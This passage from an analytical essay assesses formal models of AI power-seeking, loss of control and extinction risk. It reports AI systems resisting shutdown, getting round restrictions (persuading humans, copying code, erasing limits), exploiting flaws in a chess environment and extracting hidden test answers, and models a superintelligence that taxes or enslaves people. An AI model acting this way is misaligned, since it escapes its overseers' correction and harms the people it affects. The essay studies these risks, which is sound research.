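where $R(s)$ is the reward in $s$ itself, $V_R^*$ is the best total reward available from $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$ measures patience, from 0 for an agent that ignores the future to nearly 1 for one that cares about it almost as much as the present. The average is over possible reward functions. If rewards are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a very patient machine has a power of 0.5 in the off state and 0.75 on the right, because 0.75 is the average of the highest of three draws.

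The result depends heavily on how patient the machine is. A machine with $\gamma = 0$ compares only the next state on the left with the next state on the right, so it turns right half the time, no matter how many outcomes lie beyond.

The choice that gives more power isn't always the best one either. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a machine can go to a place from which it can reach three outcomes, or take a more direct route to two of those three. The first choice gives more power (0.75 against 0.67), but the direct route is best for two-thirds of goals.

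"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" assumes a finite world that the agent can observe completely, and an agent that always acts optimally. The paper doesn't claim to prove that a superintelligence would seek power, and it says there is not yet a formal understanding of when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

### From open options to human disempowerment

Joe Carlsmith makes an informal version of the further argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He argues that capable agents with problematic goals may by default try to gain and keep power, which sets them against the humans who don't want them to succeed. If the agents are capable enough, or if enough of them seek power in this way, humans could permanently lose power.

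Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this takes much more than the usual thesis. Power could help with many goals without many agents pursuing it, and many agents could pursue it without going far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He thinks the leading arguments don't establish that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

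The three-quarters result shows why the strength of a preference matters. It counts a goal that slightly favours turning right in the same way as one that strongly favours it. Suppose that resisting shutdown means a fight, and that the damage makes every state on the right worth $c$ less to the machine from then on. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of goals that still favour turning right is

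$$\frac{3}{4} - c + \frac{c^4}{4}.$$

With $c = 0.5$, the share falls from 75 to 27 per cent. A defender of the argument can answer that a superintelligence would win the fight and lose almost nothing, which brings the share back to about 75 per cent. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend on an assumption about capability that isn't in the theorem.

The bank example also works only for agents with scruples. In the two-goods model, the machine's goal gives no weight to $y$, so it has no such restraint. Thorstad accepts that such a machine would be dangerous but questions whether developers would build and deploy one. He notes that language models understand moral instructions well. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research. This is some evidence against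 the crudest stories about machines that take their goals literally. It is weaker evidence about how a system would act, since the model that METR caught extracting hidden answers could presumably have explained why cheating is wrong.

Thorstad has three more specific objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem. One is that the theorem supports a different premise from the one in dispute. A tendency to avoid shutdown explains why people might fail to stop a machine that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. A machine whose goal is to save whales would also have a reason to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they present this as an extrapolation.

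In another objection, engineers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine end states and the alternative has three, the same counting argument implies that 75 per cent of goals favour Dreamland. Either engineers can remove the danger by adding harmless states, or a clever machine would treat all nine states as much the same, and counting states is a poor guide to what it would do.

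A defender could say that each end state should differ from the others in ways the machine might care about. Being off would then be one outcome, while staying on would allow many. I think this is the best answer available, but someone has to decide which differences count, just as someone had to decide whether to list 990 deadly futures separately or as one.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearrangements of it. If it values being off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will switch itself off, even though most ways of shuffling those numbers would make it stay on. The objection is correct if we know the goal. If we don't, the rearrangements can represent our uncertainty, but only if we have no reason to think some are more likely than others. Turner and colleagues admit that we do have one, because designers usually try to choose good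 rewards.

Dmitri Gallow, known for work on what he calls instrumental divergence, rejects a different step. As Thorstad reports, Gallow agrees that a superintelligence might tend to keep its options open but doubts that this would lead it to disempower people. Removing them could close off options because the machine would have fewer agents to interact with. A tendency to keep options open is also weaker than a tendency to make them as secure as possible. For example, a machine that faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown each year still has its options, and it needs a further reason to attack the people who might turn it off. A very patient machine may have that reason, because small annual risks add up. It would be more likely to attack if attacking were less risky than waiting and it had no safer way to protect itself.

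In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney examines whether we should expect power-seeking before we know anything specific about a machine. Any such prediction is difficult partly because we can't always say which of two positions gives more power. A steelworks is more useful than a newspaper to a machine that makes paperclips, but less useful to one that is trying to win elections. Turner and colleagues' theorem ranks two positions only when one contains a copy of the other's options, which isn't the case in most real choices. A position of absolute control would avoid the problem because it includes the options of all the others, but relying on it means assuming that absolute control is within reach.

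The ranking can also depend on the agent's skill. Turner and colleagues describe a state with three possible outcomes, two of which require finding a single action among an astronomical number. A perfect agent has more power in that state than in one with two easily reached outcomes, but a learner that will never find the rare actions has less power there.

Researchers have since tried to drop the assumption of optimal behaviour. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. His paper with Tadepalli covers "retargetable" decision-makers, whose choices change when someone changes their parameters. Krakovna and Kramar have also built on the model to study trained agents. These extensions address the objection that no real system is optimal, but not Thorstad's objection about the step to disempowerment.

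Training also affects which goals we should count. If training never involves shutdown, it might not constrain the rewards of the four end states, and the three-quarters figure could still hold. But if every goal that fits the training ranks the off state first when people ask for shutdown, none of the remaining goals favours resistance. An author who applies the theorem to a trained system therefore has to say what the training covered and how the system's goal carries over to new situations.

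### One argument from training to loss of control

Maier and colleagues try to connect all of this in a single argument, which starts with ordinary machine learning. People often assume that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. In fact, how far the model falls short of the best possible one is the sum of three errors:

$$\text{excess error} = \text{optimisation error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{approximation error}.$$

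Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best model. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations in which the model will be used. Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent every function. None of the three can be negative and in practice none is zero, so the model almost certainly fails to satisfy its objective exactly. This conclusion is correct but is weak evidence of danger, since a model that makes one trivial mistake in a billion answers also fails to satisfy its objective exactly.

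The objective is also an imperfect statement of what the developers want, because nobody can write down all of people's preferences. Maier and colleagues apply recent theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on Goodhart's law under very strong optimisation. The outcome depends on how often extreme values occur (the "tails"). If extreme differences in true value are more common than extreme errors in the measure, further optimisation keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

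A small example shows the harmful case. Suppose there are 1,000 policies. For 999 of them, the score equals the true value, and these values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The remaining policy exploits a flaw in the scoring, so it scores 100 although its true value is −50. Developers test a random sample of the policies and use the highest-scoring policy in that sample.

| Policies tested | Chance of picking the exploit | Average true value of the policy used |
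|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 per cent | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1 per cent | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10 per cent | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 per cent | −50 |

A moderate search does better than none, but a thorough one is certain to find the exploit. If the flawed policy had scored 5 instead of 100, a large search would almost never have selected it, and testing more policies would have been safe.

Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't know in advance which case they are in, because they can't write down the true goal and so can't measure the errors. They call the harmful case a plausible default because a proxy for complex human preferences leaves many things unconstrained. This is a reason to worry but not a proof, since the theorems they rely on cover only particular families of probability distributions. If we don't know how common extreme errors are, we can't conclude that they are common enough to cause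 harm.

The last part of the argument assumes instrumental convergence, in that a general-purpose agent with the wrong goal would resist correction and eventually escape control as its abilities grew. Maier and colleagues cite supporting experiments, such as one in which OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in a chess environment when told to beat an opponent that was too strong for them. The experiment is a good example of Goodhart's law, but exploiting flaws in a chess environment is very different from escaping human control.

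They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, for example by stopping training early or restricting the size of models. In the table, a limit of ten policies would be excellent and a limit of 100 would be worse than picking at random. A limit is attractive to someone who doesn't know about the exploit, but that person can't tell which limit to choose.

### A superintelligence that wants our zinc

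In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) accepts many of the pessimists' assumptions but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Thompson imagines a machine that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. If a government can punish theft, and punishing it costs less than tolerating it, the machine trades for the zinc. If the machine is too strong to punish but people can move their production to a rival machine, it may take only part of their zinc so that they stay.

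In a worse case, people have nowhere to go. The machine can steal everything now, after which people have little reason to produce more, or it can take a smaller share every year. Let $S$ be what it gets from stealing everything, $s$ what it gets in each later year, and $T$ what it gets each year from a tax. If it values next year's zinc at $\delta$ times this year's, it prefers the tax when

$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \geq S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}.$$

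Suppose $S = 100$, $T = 30$ and $s = 10$. The machine then prefers the tax if $\delta$ is at least $70/90$, or about 0.78. At $\delta = 0.9$, the tax is worth 300 and theft 190. At $\delta = 0.5$, the tax is worth 60 and theft 110. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it could last indefinitely.

Thompson also considers a machine that gets only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough for themselves, so that there is little to steal. If the machine is patient enough, it will pay them in advance to produce more. If trade is worth 20 to it and ignoring people is worth 15, it will pay as long as it values goods delivered later at 75 per cent or more of what they would be worth immediately, and otherwise it will leave people alone. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a machine that people can't punish, escape or rely on to be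 patient.

This result depends on Thompson's assumption that $T$ is greater than $s$, meaning that the machine earns more each year from people it taxes than from people it has robbed. If it could instead take over the land and run its own mines, bringing in 40 a year, theft would be better at every level of patience. At $\delta = 0.9$, theft would be worth 460 and the tax 300. The gap would widen as $\delta$ rises, so a more patient machine would have more reason to replace us.

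Thompson's defence is comparative advantage. Even if a superintelligence were better than people at mining zinc, it might have more valuable things to do and could leave the mining to them. This is a good argument if people use nothing the machine wants, but they use land, energy and air, which it might want. He briefly discusses a machine that doesn't need anything from humans, and suggests that they might bribe it to limit the harm. He doesn't model this case, and it is hard to see what humans could offer.

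Even when the model works as intended, the result could count as a catastrophe if the failure condition is permanent loss of control. The machine that taxes people rules them as what Thompson calls a rational autocrat. He applies the same reasoning to a machine that enslaves people and looks after their health because healthy slaves produce more.

Patience has opposite effects in Turner and colleagues' model and in Thompson's. In Turner and colleagues' model, a machine that ignores the future has no tendency to keep its options open, which suggests that developers could make AI safer by making it short-sighted. Thompson warns that such designs could backfire, because in his model the short-sighted machine is the one that steals everything. The two results are compatible because Turner and colleagues model whether a machine would seek power, while Thompson models how it would treat people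 once it had power. A specification that includes both stages has to state how patient the machine is.

None of these models ends in extinction without further assumptions:

| Model | Assumptions that produce the result | Conclusion | Further assumptions needed for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | A fixed goal omits something people value; trade-offs get worse; the omitted attribute can fall far enough; optimisation is complete | People's utility falls to any chosen level or below | People die without the omitted good, the machine can use it up and nobody stops it |
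| Turner and colleagues | Optimal behaviour in a finite world; concern for the long run; every rearrangement of rewards counts equally | Most goals favour the side with more outcomes, which often means avoiding shutdown | The machine's real goal is one of these, and pursuing it involves killing people |
| Maier and colleagues | Imperfect training and objectives; extreme errors are common enough; instrumental convergence; no limit on optimisation | People lose control | The machine has a reason to kill people once it is in control, and the means to do it |
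| Thompson | The machine wants what people produce, and people can punish it, leave or rely on its patience | The machine trades with people or takes only part of their output | People's output is worth less to the machine than the resources they use |

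## Why a realistic specification resists analysis

Each model in the previous section needed extra assumptions before it resulted in any deaths. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) suspect that a richer model that included all of these assumptions would be too complicated for anyone to solve. They ask what a model would have to contain for us to learn from it whether AI will cause our extinction, but take no position on the answer. They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it is real.

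### Three versions of the law

The paper examines "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", the hypothesis that virtually any goal will lead to human extinction if a machine pursues it to the extreme. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of posts that overlaps with the paper, distinguishes this weak version of the law from claims about how much optimisation is dangerous.

Let $G$ be a goal and $O$ an amount of optimisation power, meaning roughly how effectively a machine can search for outcomes that score highly and bring them about. The weak version and a stronger, uniform version differ only in the order of "for every" ($\forall$) and "there is some" ($\exists$):

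$$\text{Weak: } \forall G\ \exists O \text{ such that pursuing } G \text{ with power } O \text{ kills everyone}$$

$$\text{Uniform: } \exists O\ \forall G \text{, pursuing } G \text{ with power } O \text{ or more kills everyone}$$

Both versions allow a few exceptions, such as the goal of switching off immediately.

Suppose the goals are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and a machine with goal $n$ is harmless until its power reaches $n$, after which it kills everyone. The weak version is true, because every goal has a lethal level of power. The uniform version is false, because no single level is lethal for every goal. At power 1,000, for example, goal 1,001 and every later goal are still harmless. If the list stopped at goal 1,000,000, the uniform version would also be true, because a power of 1,000,000 would be lethal for every goal. Even then, a machine with a power of 50 would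 be lethal with goal 3 and harmless with goal 900,000.

To tell these cases apart, we need a quantitative version that relates the goal and the machine's power to how good or bad the outcome is. We could then calculate when further optimisation starts to hurt people, when they would have been better off without the machine, and when they die. In the two-goods model, where people needed one unit of $y$, more optimisation became harmful at $x = 5$ and fatal just after $x = 9$. If a machine moved slowly between those points, people would have time to notice and stop it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) is a start, since it formalises the ordinary law without assuming that a measure's errors are independent of the true value. Someone would still have to work out which outcomes mean extinction and how much power it takes to reach them.

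A person can accept the weak version and still think, without contradiction, that AI is safe, because real machines might never reach the lethal level. An author who relies on the law therefore also has to show that the specified system reaches that level for its particular goal.

### What an informative model has to contain

Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with an example in which Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. They can check Bob's argument without an accurate model of the whole flight, but a model in which the Moon stands still is useless, however good the rest of its physics is.

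Kovarik and colleagues want to check an argument that has four steps. First, we can't specify our values exactly, because concepts such as "happy" and "alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. Second, a machine with an inexact goal has a reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. Third, people depend on those surroundings, so enough disruption kills them. Fourth, a powerful enough machine will get around any restrictions we place on it.

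To illustrate the last step, they imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a human to act for it, upload its code to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or use a trick nobody had foreseen.

A model that can test the whole argument has to meet these conditions:

1. **Human concepts are not basic elements.** If the machine has two actions labelled "help" and "harm", the model can't show that values are hard to specify.
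2. **The machine can change or dismantle almost anything.** Gather Town, a virtual venue for online conferences, contains many objects, but they are inert.
3. **Some outcomes represent human extinction.** A crash in a boat-racing game might represent the captain's death, but that isn't enough.
4. **The machine has some way round restrictions.** At least one of the following must be true: other agents or powerful processes respond flexibly to what the machine does; it can copy itself; its constraints are part of the world it acts in; or the world works in ways its designer doesn't know about. The characters in *The Sims* are too inflexible to count as responsive agents. Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a virtual computer, does allow copying.
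5. **Somebody has tried to make the model realistic.** Its designers must have built or chosen it mainly because it is a reasonably accurate model of the subject. Bob can't just make up a speed for the Moon.

A model could meet all five conditions and still mislead us, just as a model of the rocket's flight could include the Moon's motion but not its diameter.

Kovarik and colleagues would also like the model to be formally solvable, meaning that an outstanding team of experts could find a near-optimal strategy for each goal of interest and prove that it is near-optimal. A model that isn't solvable can still be useful for experiments, but not for proofs about what the machine would do.

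The conditions make this much harder. If a world has 300 parts and the machine can leave each one intact or dismantle it, there are $2^{300}$ possible states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That many states could still be manageable if the parts were interchangeable, because only the number dismantled would matter and there would be just 301 cases. But a world that contains people has parts as different as hearts and doorknobs, so it also matters which ones are dismantled.

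Responsive agents make analysis harder because the experts have to work out how those agents would respond. If the machine can copy itself, the number of agents isn't fixed. If its constraints are part of the world, its actions can change which actions are available later. A proof needs the rules of the world, but it could still be possible when the machine's designer doesn't fully know them. One person could write the rules for use in the proof, and another, who knows less about them, could design the machine.

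Kovarik and colleagues observe that each condition seems to make a model more complex, but they don't prove that informative models must be unsolvable. They accept that we might be able to divide the question into independent parts and study those with simpler models. We can read the models in the previous section as attempts to do this. But the parts may not be independent. For example, the two-goods model shows what happens when a machine takes $y$ from people, but it assumes that nobody stops the machine, which is what the step about restrictions is supposed to show.

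### Chess, a red square and a simulated world

Three examples show how the conditions work. One is chess. Another is a simple decision process, in which a robot moves around a grid and everyone dies if it steps on a red square. The last is an imaginary perfect simulation of our world.

| Condition | Chess | Grid with a red square | Perfect simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human concepts are not basic elements | No; the rules define winning | No; the rules define the deadly square | Yes |
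| Almost anything can be dismantled | No | No | Yes |
| Extinction can happen | No | Yes, by definition | Yes |
| There is a way round restrictions | Yes, if the opponent adapts | No | Yes |
| Honest attempt at realism | Yes, as a model of a board game | No | Yes |
| Experts can solve it | Not so far | Yes | No |

The formal rules of chess accurately model two people playing chess, but that game involves no deaths. If we treat chess as a metaphor for a war between medieval kingdoms, the scenario includes deaths, but the rules no longer model it accurately. It would be wrong to combine the accuracy of the first reading with the deaths in the second. Formal solvability is also a demanding standard. Programs beat every human player at chess, yet nobody has proved what the best play from the opening position is. Some variants of poker are solvable in this sense.

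The grid is easy to solve. Suppose the robot earns 10 points if it reaches its target by crossing the red square and 8 if it goes around. It will cross, and everyone will die. If we subtract 100 points for stepping on the red square, it will go around. This one rule makes the robot safe, but only because the model defines extinction exactly.

The perfect simulation meets every condition except solvability, as does the real world. Small changes can make the simulation uninformative. If it covers a distant part of the universe with no people in it, nothing in it can represent our extinction. If the simulated people care only about one known variable, their values are easy to specify. Kovarik and colleagues also imagine a model of the Earth inside the shooting game *Doom*, where real people control the characters and talk to one another. Their idea of fun would be hard to define, and the machine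 could persuade them to help it, but it couldn't take the scenery apart.

### Defining extinction inside a model

To say that a state of a formal model represents extinction, we need an interpretation $\varphi$, which matches each state $\omega$ of the model with a state of the real world. We can then call $\omega$ an extinction-level state if everyone on Earth is dead in $\varphi(\omega)$. A goal leads towards extinction if, above some point in its ranking of outcomes, every outcome is an extinction-level state:

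$$\exists \omega_0\ \forall \omega:\quad \omega \geq_G \omega_0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{everyone is dead in } \varphi(\omega)$$

Here $\omega \geq_G \omega_0$ means that the goal $G$ ranks $\omega$ at least as high as $\omega_0$. In the two-goods model where people need a unit of $y$, the goal of maximising $x$ fits this definition, because everyone is dead in every state where $x$ is more than 9. The law is true in a model if most goals fit the definition, for some reasonable meaning of "most".

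This definition is only partly mathematical. Nobody can list the states of the real world, so $\varphi$ has to be an informal description in words. A careless choice of $\varphi$ can make the law trivially true. For example, we could take any model and say that each of its states represents the Earth exploding. The conditions therefore include an honest attempt at realism.

Anyone who can describe the extinction-level states exactly can also tell the machine to avoid them, as we did with the red square. In the two-goods model, we could tell the machine to maximise whichever of $x$ and $y$ is smaller. It would then stop at (5, 5), the best outcome for people. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* conjectures that, with some caveats, the law is false in every model simple enough to analyse formally. The law could still be true in the real world, where we have no complete list of the things people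 need.

The modeler might avoid this problem by knowing which states are deadly without telling the machine's designer. Suppose that people need 1,000 different things and the designer can name only 900. The law could then be true of every goal the designer can write down. But this result would depend on an assumption about how much the designer knows, which the modeler would also have to defend.

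### Predicting a better player

An analyst also has to work out what a machine that plans better than the analyst will do. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he wanted to write about the first human with artificially enhanced intelligence. An editor rejected the idea and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

A realistic specification is hard to analyze because, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues, less intelligent agents can't predict exactly what more intelligent ones will do in any domain too complicated for perfect play. If you could always predict Deep Blue's exact moves, you could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. One reader objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. Given enough time, they could, so the principle applies only to predictions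 made without such a calculation. Doing the calculation wouldn't help much with a dangerous machine anyway, because it amounts to running the machine.

We can still predict that Deep Blue will win. The entry *Vingean uncertainty* compares it with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. Suppose there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which Deep Blue will choose, so you give each a probability of 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move that looks like a blunder is also much more likely to be a blunder if RandomBlue made it than if Deep Blue did.

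So we can argue that a superintelligence's plan would succeed without describing the plan, but only if we know that the machine is trying to win. In an essay for a contest on the future of AI, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that we can't assume we know a machine's goal. For example, a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze might really prefer red floors, and might paint the ground red once it had paint. To find out which goal it has, we need to predict what it will do, which is the problem we were trying to solve.

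They call this the prediction problem and think it may be insoluble. Their main argument runs as follows:

1. No intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed up the reasons.
2. If we had a fairly simple test that showed for certain whether an AI would act safely, a sufficiently intelligent AI could apply the test to itself.
3. It would then know the result of its deliberation in advance, which step 1 rules out. No such test can exist.

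We can know something about a decision without knowing the decision itself, which the argument overlooks. Before a chess program runs, we can be certain that it will choose a legal move, though we don't know which one. A proof could similarly show that an AI's decisions always stay within certain limits. The argument is more convincing for a machine that is free to weigh up whether to harm people, because no limit determines its decision in advance.

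Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that their argument rules out only certainty. People often predict their own decisions with high confidence, such as that they won't have ice cream for dinner. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want any estimate of an AI's safety to have a provable margin of error, and they know of no reliable way to provide one. They also cite a theorem from 1970 that a good controller must contain a model of the system it controls. A controller for a superintelligence might then have to be about as complex as the superintelligence, and just as hard to trust. That may be true if the controller has to manage everything the superintelligence does. A controller can be much simpler if it only has to keep one quantity within bounds, as a thermostat does with temperature.

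### What computability theory rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, offer what looks like a proof that the problem is insoluble. They consider a test, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, that would tell us whether any program $R$ with any input $D$ will harm humans. Their proof relies on Turing's theorem about whether programs stop:

1. Suppose that the test exists and always gives the right answer.
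2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and, if $T$ stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if $T$ stops.
4. By applying the test to the new program, we could find out whether $T$ stops. We could do this for every $T$ and $I$, which Turing proved impossible, so the test can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing it.

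The proof is valid, but it rules out only a single test that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risks, points out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet we can prove Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues concede part of this point, saying that approximate answers are still possible if we accept some risk of error.

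Tiny programs show the difference clearly. In a 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues discussed the "busy beaver" problem, which concerns how much a simple machine with a given number of internal states can do before it stops. They noted that about 40 machines with five states seemed to run forever but that nobody had proved it. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have since settled every five-state case, proving for each of the 181,385,789 machines they checked whether it stops. No method can work for all machines of every size, so they combined several methods that each worked for many machines and wrote separate proofs for the last 13. One of those enters an endless loop only after more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps, so watching it run would never have shown whether it stops.

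A proof about a particular program can still be out of reach. Blanchard and colleagues describe a machine with only 25 states that stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, dates from 1742 and was still unproved when they wrote. If we make the machine take a harmful action when it stops, we get a very short program that is safe only if the conjecture is true. But somebody has to build such a program on purpose, so its existence doesn't show that a useful AI would be equally hard to analyse.

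Another objection to the proof is that real computers have limited memory. A computer with $n$ bits of memory and no outside input must stop or repeat itself within $2^n$ steps, so in principle we could find out which by watching it. But even 300 bits allow $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, as many as the world with 300 parts, which is too many to step through in practice. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems "infallibly, completely, and tractably" across all finite hardware. An engineer could give up completeness and use a test that never approves an unsafe system but sometimes rejects a safe one. Such a test might reject everything, so it would help only if a useful system could pass.

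### What we can still find out

We can sometimes establish limits on what a machine could do, or on what would follow from its success, without predicting its actions. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't reach out and knock the board over. The limit AI Impacts calculated for pinball applies to any mind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns the consequences of success. It shows that every state with a high enough proxy score is bad for people, without finding the machine's strategy. An argument for extinction may therefore not need formal solvability. It would be enough to prove that every outcome above some score is deadly, without finding a near-optimal strategy for reaching one.

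These limits depend on knowing the rules. An eleventh-century engineer shown the design of a modern air conditioner might not have recognised it as a way to cool a room. Arbital warns that when we don't know all the rules of a domain, such as human psychology, we may not be able to set a low limit on a machine's success. A claim that a machine can't break a certain cipher is therefore much easier to defend than a claim that it can't persuade a guard.

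Experiments on weaker systems can provide partial evidence. An appendix published by Cold Takes describes imaginary aliens who learn that a human spaceship will reach them in ten years and experiment on mice to find out whether humans are dangerous. They might do better to rely on general reasoning. The appendix is more hopeful about experiments on small AI models, though it takes the comparison seriously. One advantage of small models over the mice is that developers often build larger systems by similar methods. Experiments on small models can also provide evidence about individual steps of the argument. For example, METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden test answers is evidence about how a system can get around restrictions, though not about whether one could kill everyone.

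The numbered goals show the limits of this evidence. If we test a machine with a power of up to 50 and nobody dies, we learn only that its goal has a number above 50. It could be 51 or 900,000. To rule out more, we would have to test more powerful machines, and if the danger is real, those tests would eventually trigger it. A good quantitative theory would help, because we could check its predictions at low power before relying on them at high power.

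Developers could also build systems that are easier to analyse. CSER argues that they could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and de Melo (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, calls for architectures with built-in alignment and a guarantee that the system will halt. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restrictions can work for a superintelligence, since we would want it to tackle problems as complex as epidemics and poverty. Their doubt is reasonable if we need to verify the whole system, but we may need to verify only the part that limits its access to the world. Web browsers run programs from strangers, and engineers protect the user mainly by restricting what those programs can reach, without predicting what each one will do. This protection sometimes fails, and a superintelligence would be much better than most attackers at finding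 the flaws.

Even if such designs are possible, developers may not use them. CSER itself warns that real programs can be complex and have unintended consequences. A specification has to state whether the system it describes was built to be analysable, because a proof about a system built that way doesn't apply to other systems.

### Does the lack of a proof count against the danger?

Some people are sceptical about the danger of superintelligence because nobody has produced a rigorous model of it. They might argue that computer scientists have proved many things about algorithms, so if superintelligence threatened everyone, somebody would have proved that too. They might add that a claim nobody can test or prove deserves little weight.

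This is a reasonable way to treat most claims, but it depends on how likely we would be to have a proof if the claim were true. Let $D$ mean that the danger is real and $N$ mean that nobody has yet found a rigorous proof of it. There can be no sound proof of a danger that isn't real, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(D \mid N) = \frac{P(D)\,P(N \mid D)}{P(D)\,P(N \mid D) + 1 - P(D)}.$$

Suppose a sceptic starts with a probability of 20 per cent that the danger is real. If researchers would have had a 90 per cent chance of proving a real danger by now ($P(N \mid D) = 0.1$), the lack of a proof should lower the sceptic's probability to about 2.4 per cent. If they would have had a 5 per cent chance, it should fall only to 19.2 per cent. The argument of Kovarik and colleagues is a reason to think that the second case is closer to the truth.

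This answer removes an objection to the claim of danger without adding any evidence for it. The difficulty of finding a proof gives someone who started at 1 per cent no reason to go higher, and anyone defending a baseless claim could cite the same difficulty. If nobody can solve a realistic model, nobody can use one to prove that a superintelligence would be safe either. The sceptic and the pessimist both have to rely on weaker evidence, such as simplified models, limits and experiments, and argue about how far it applies to more powerful machines.
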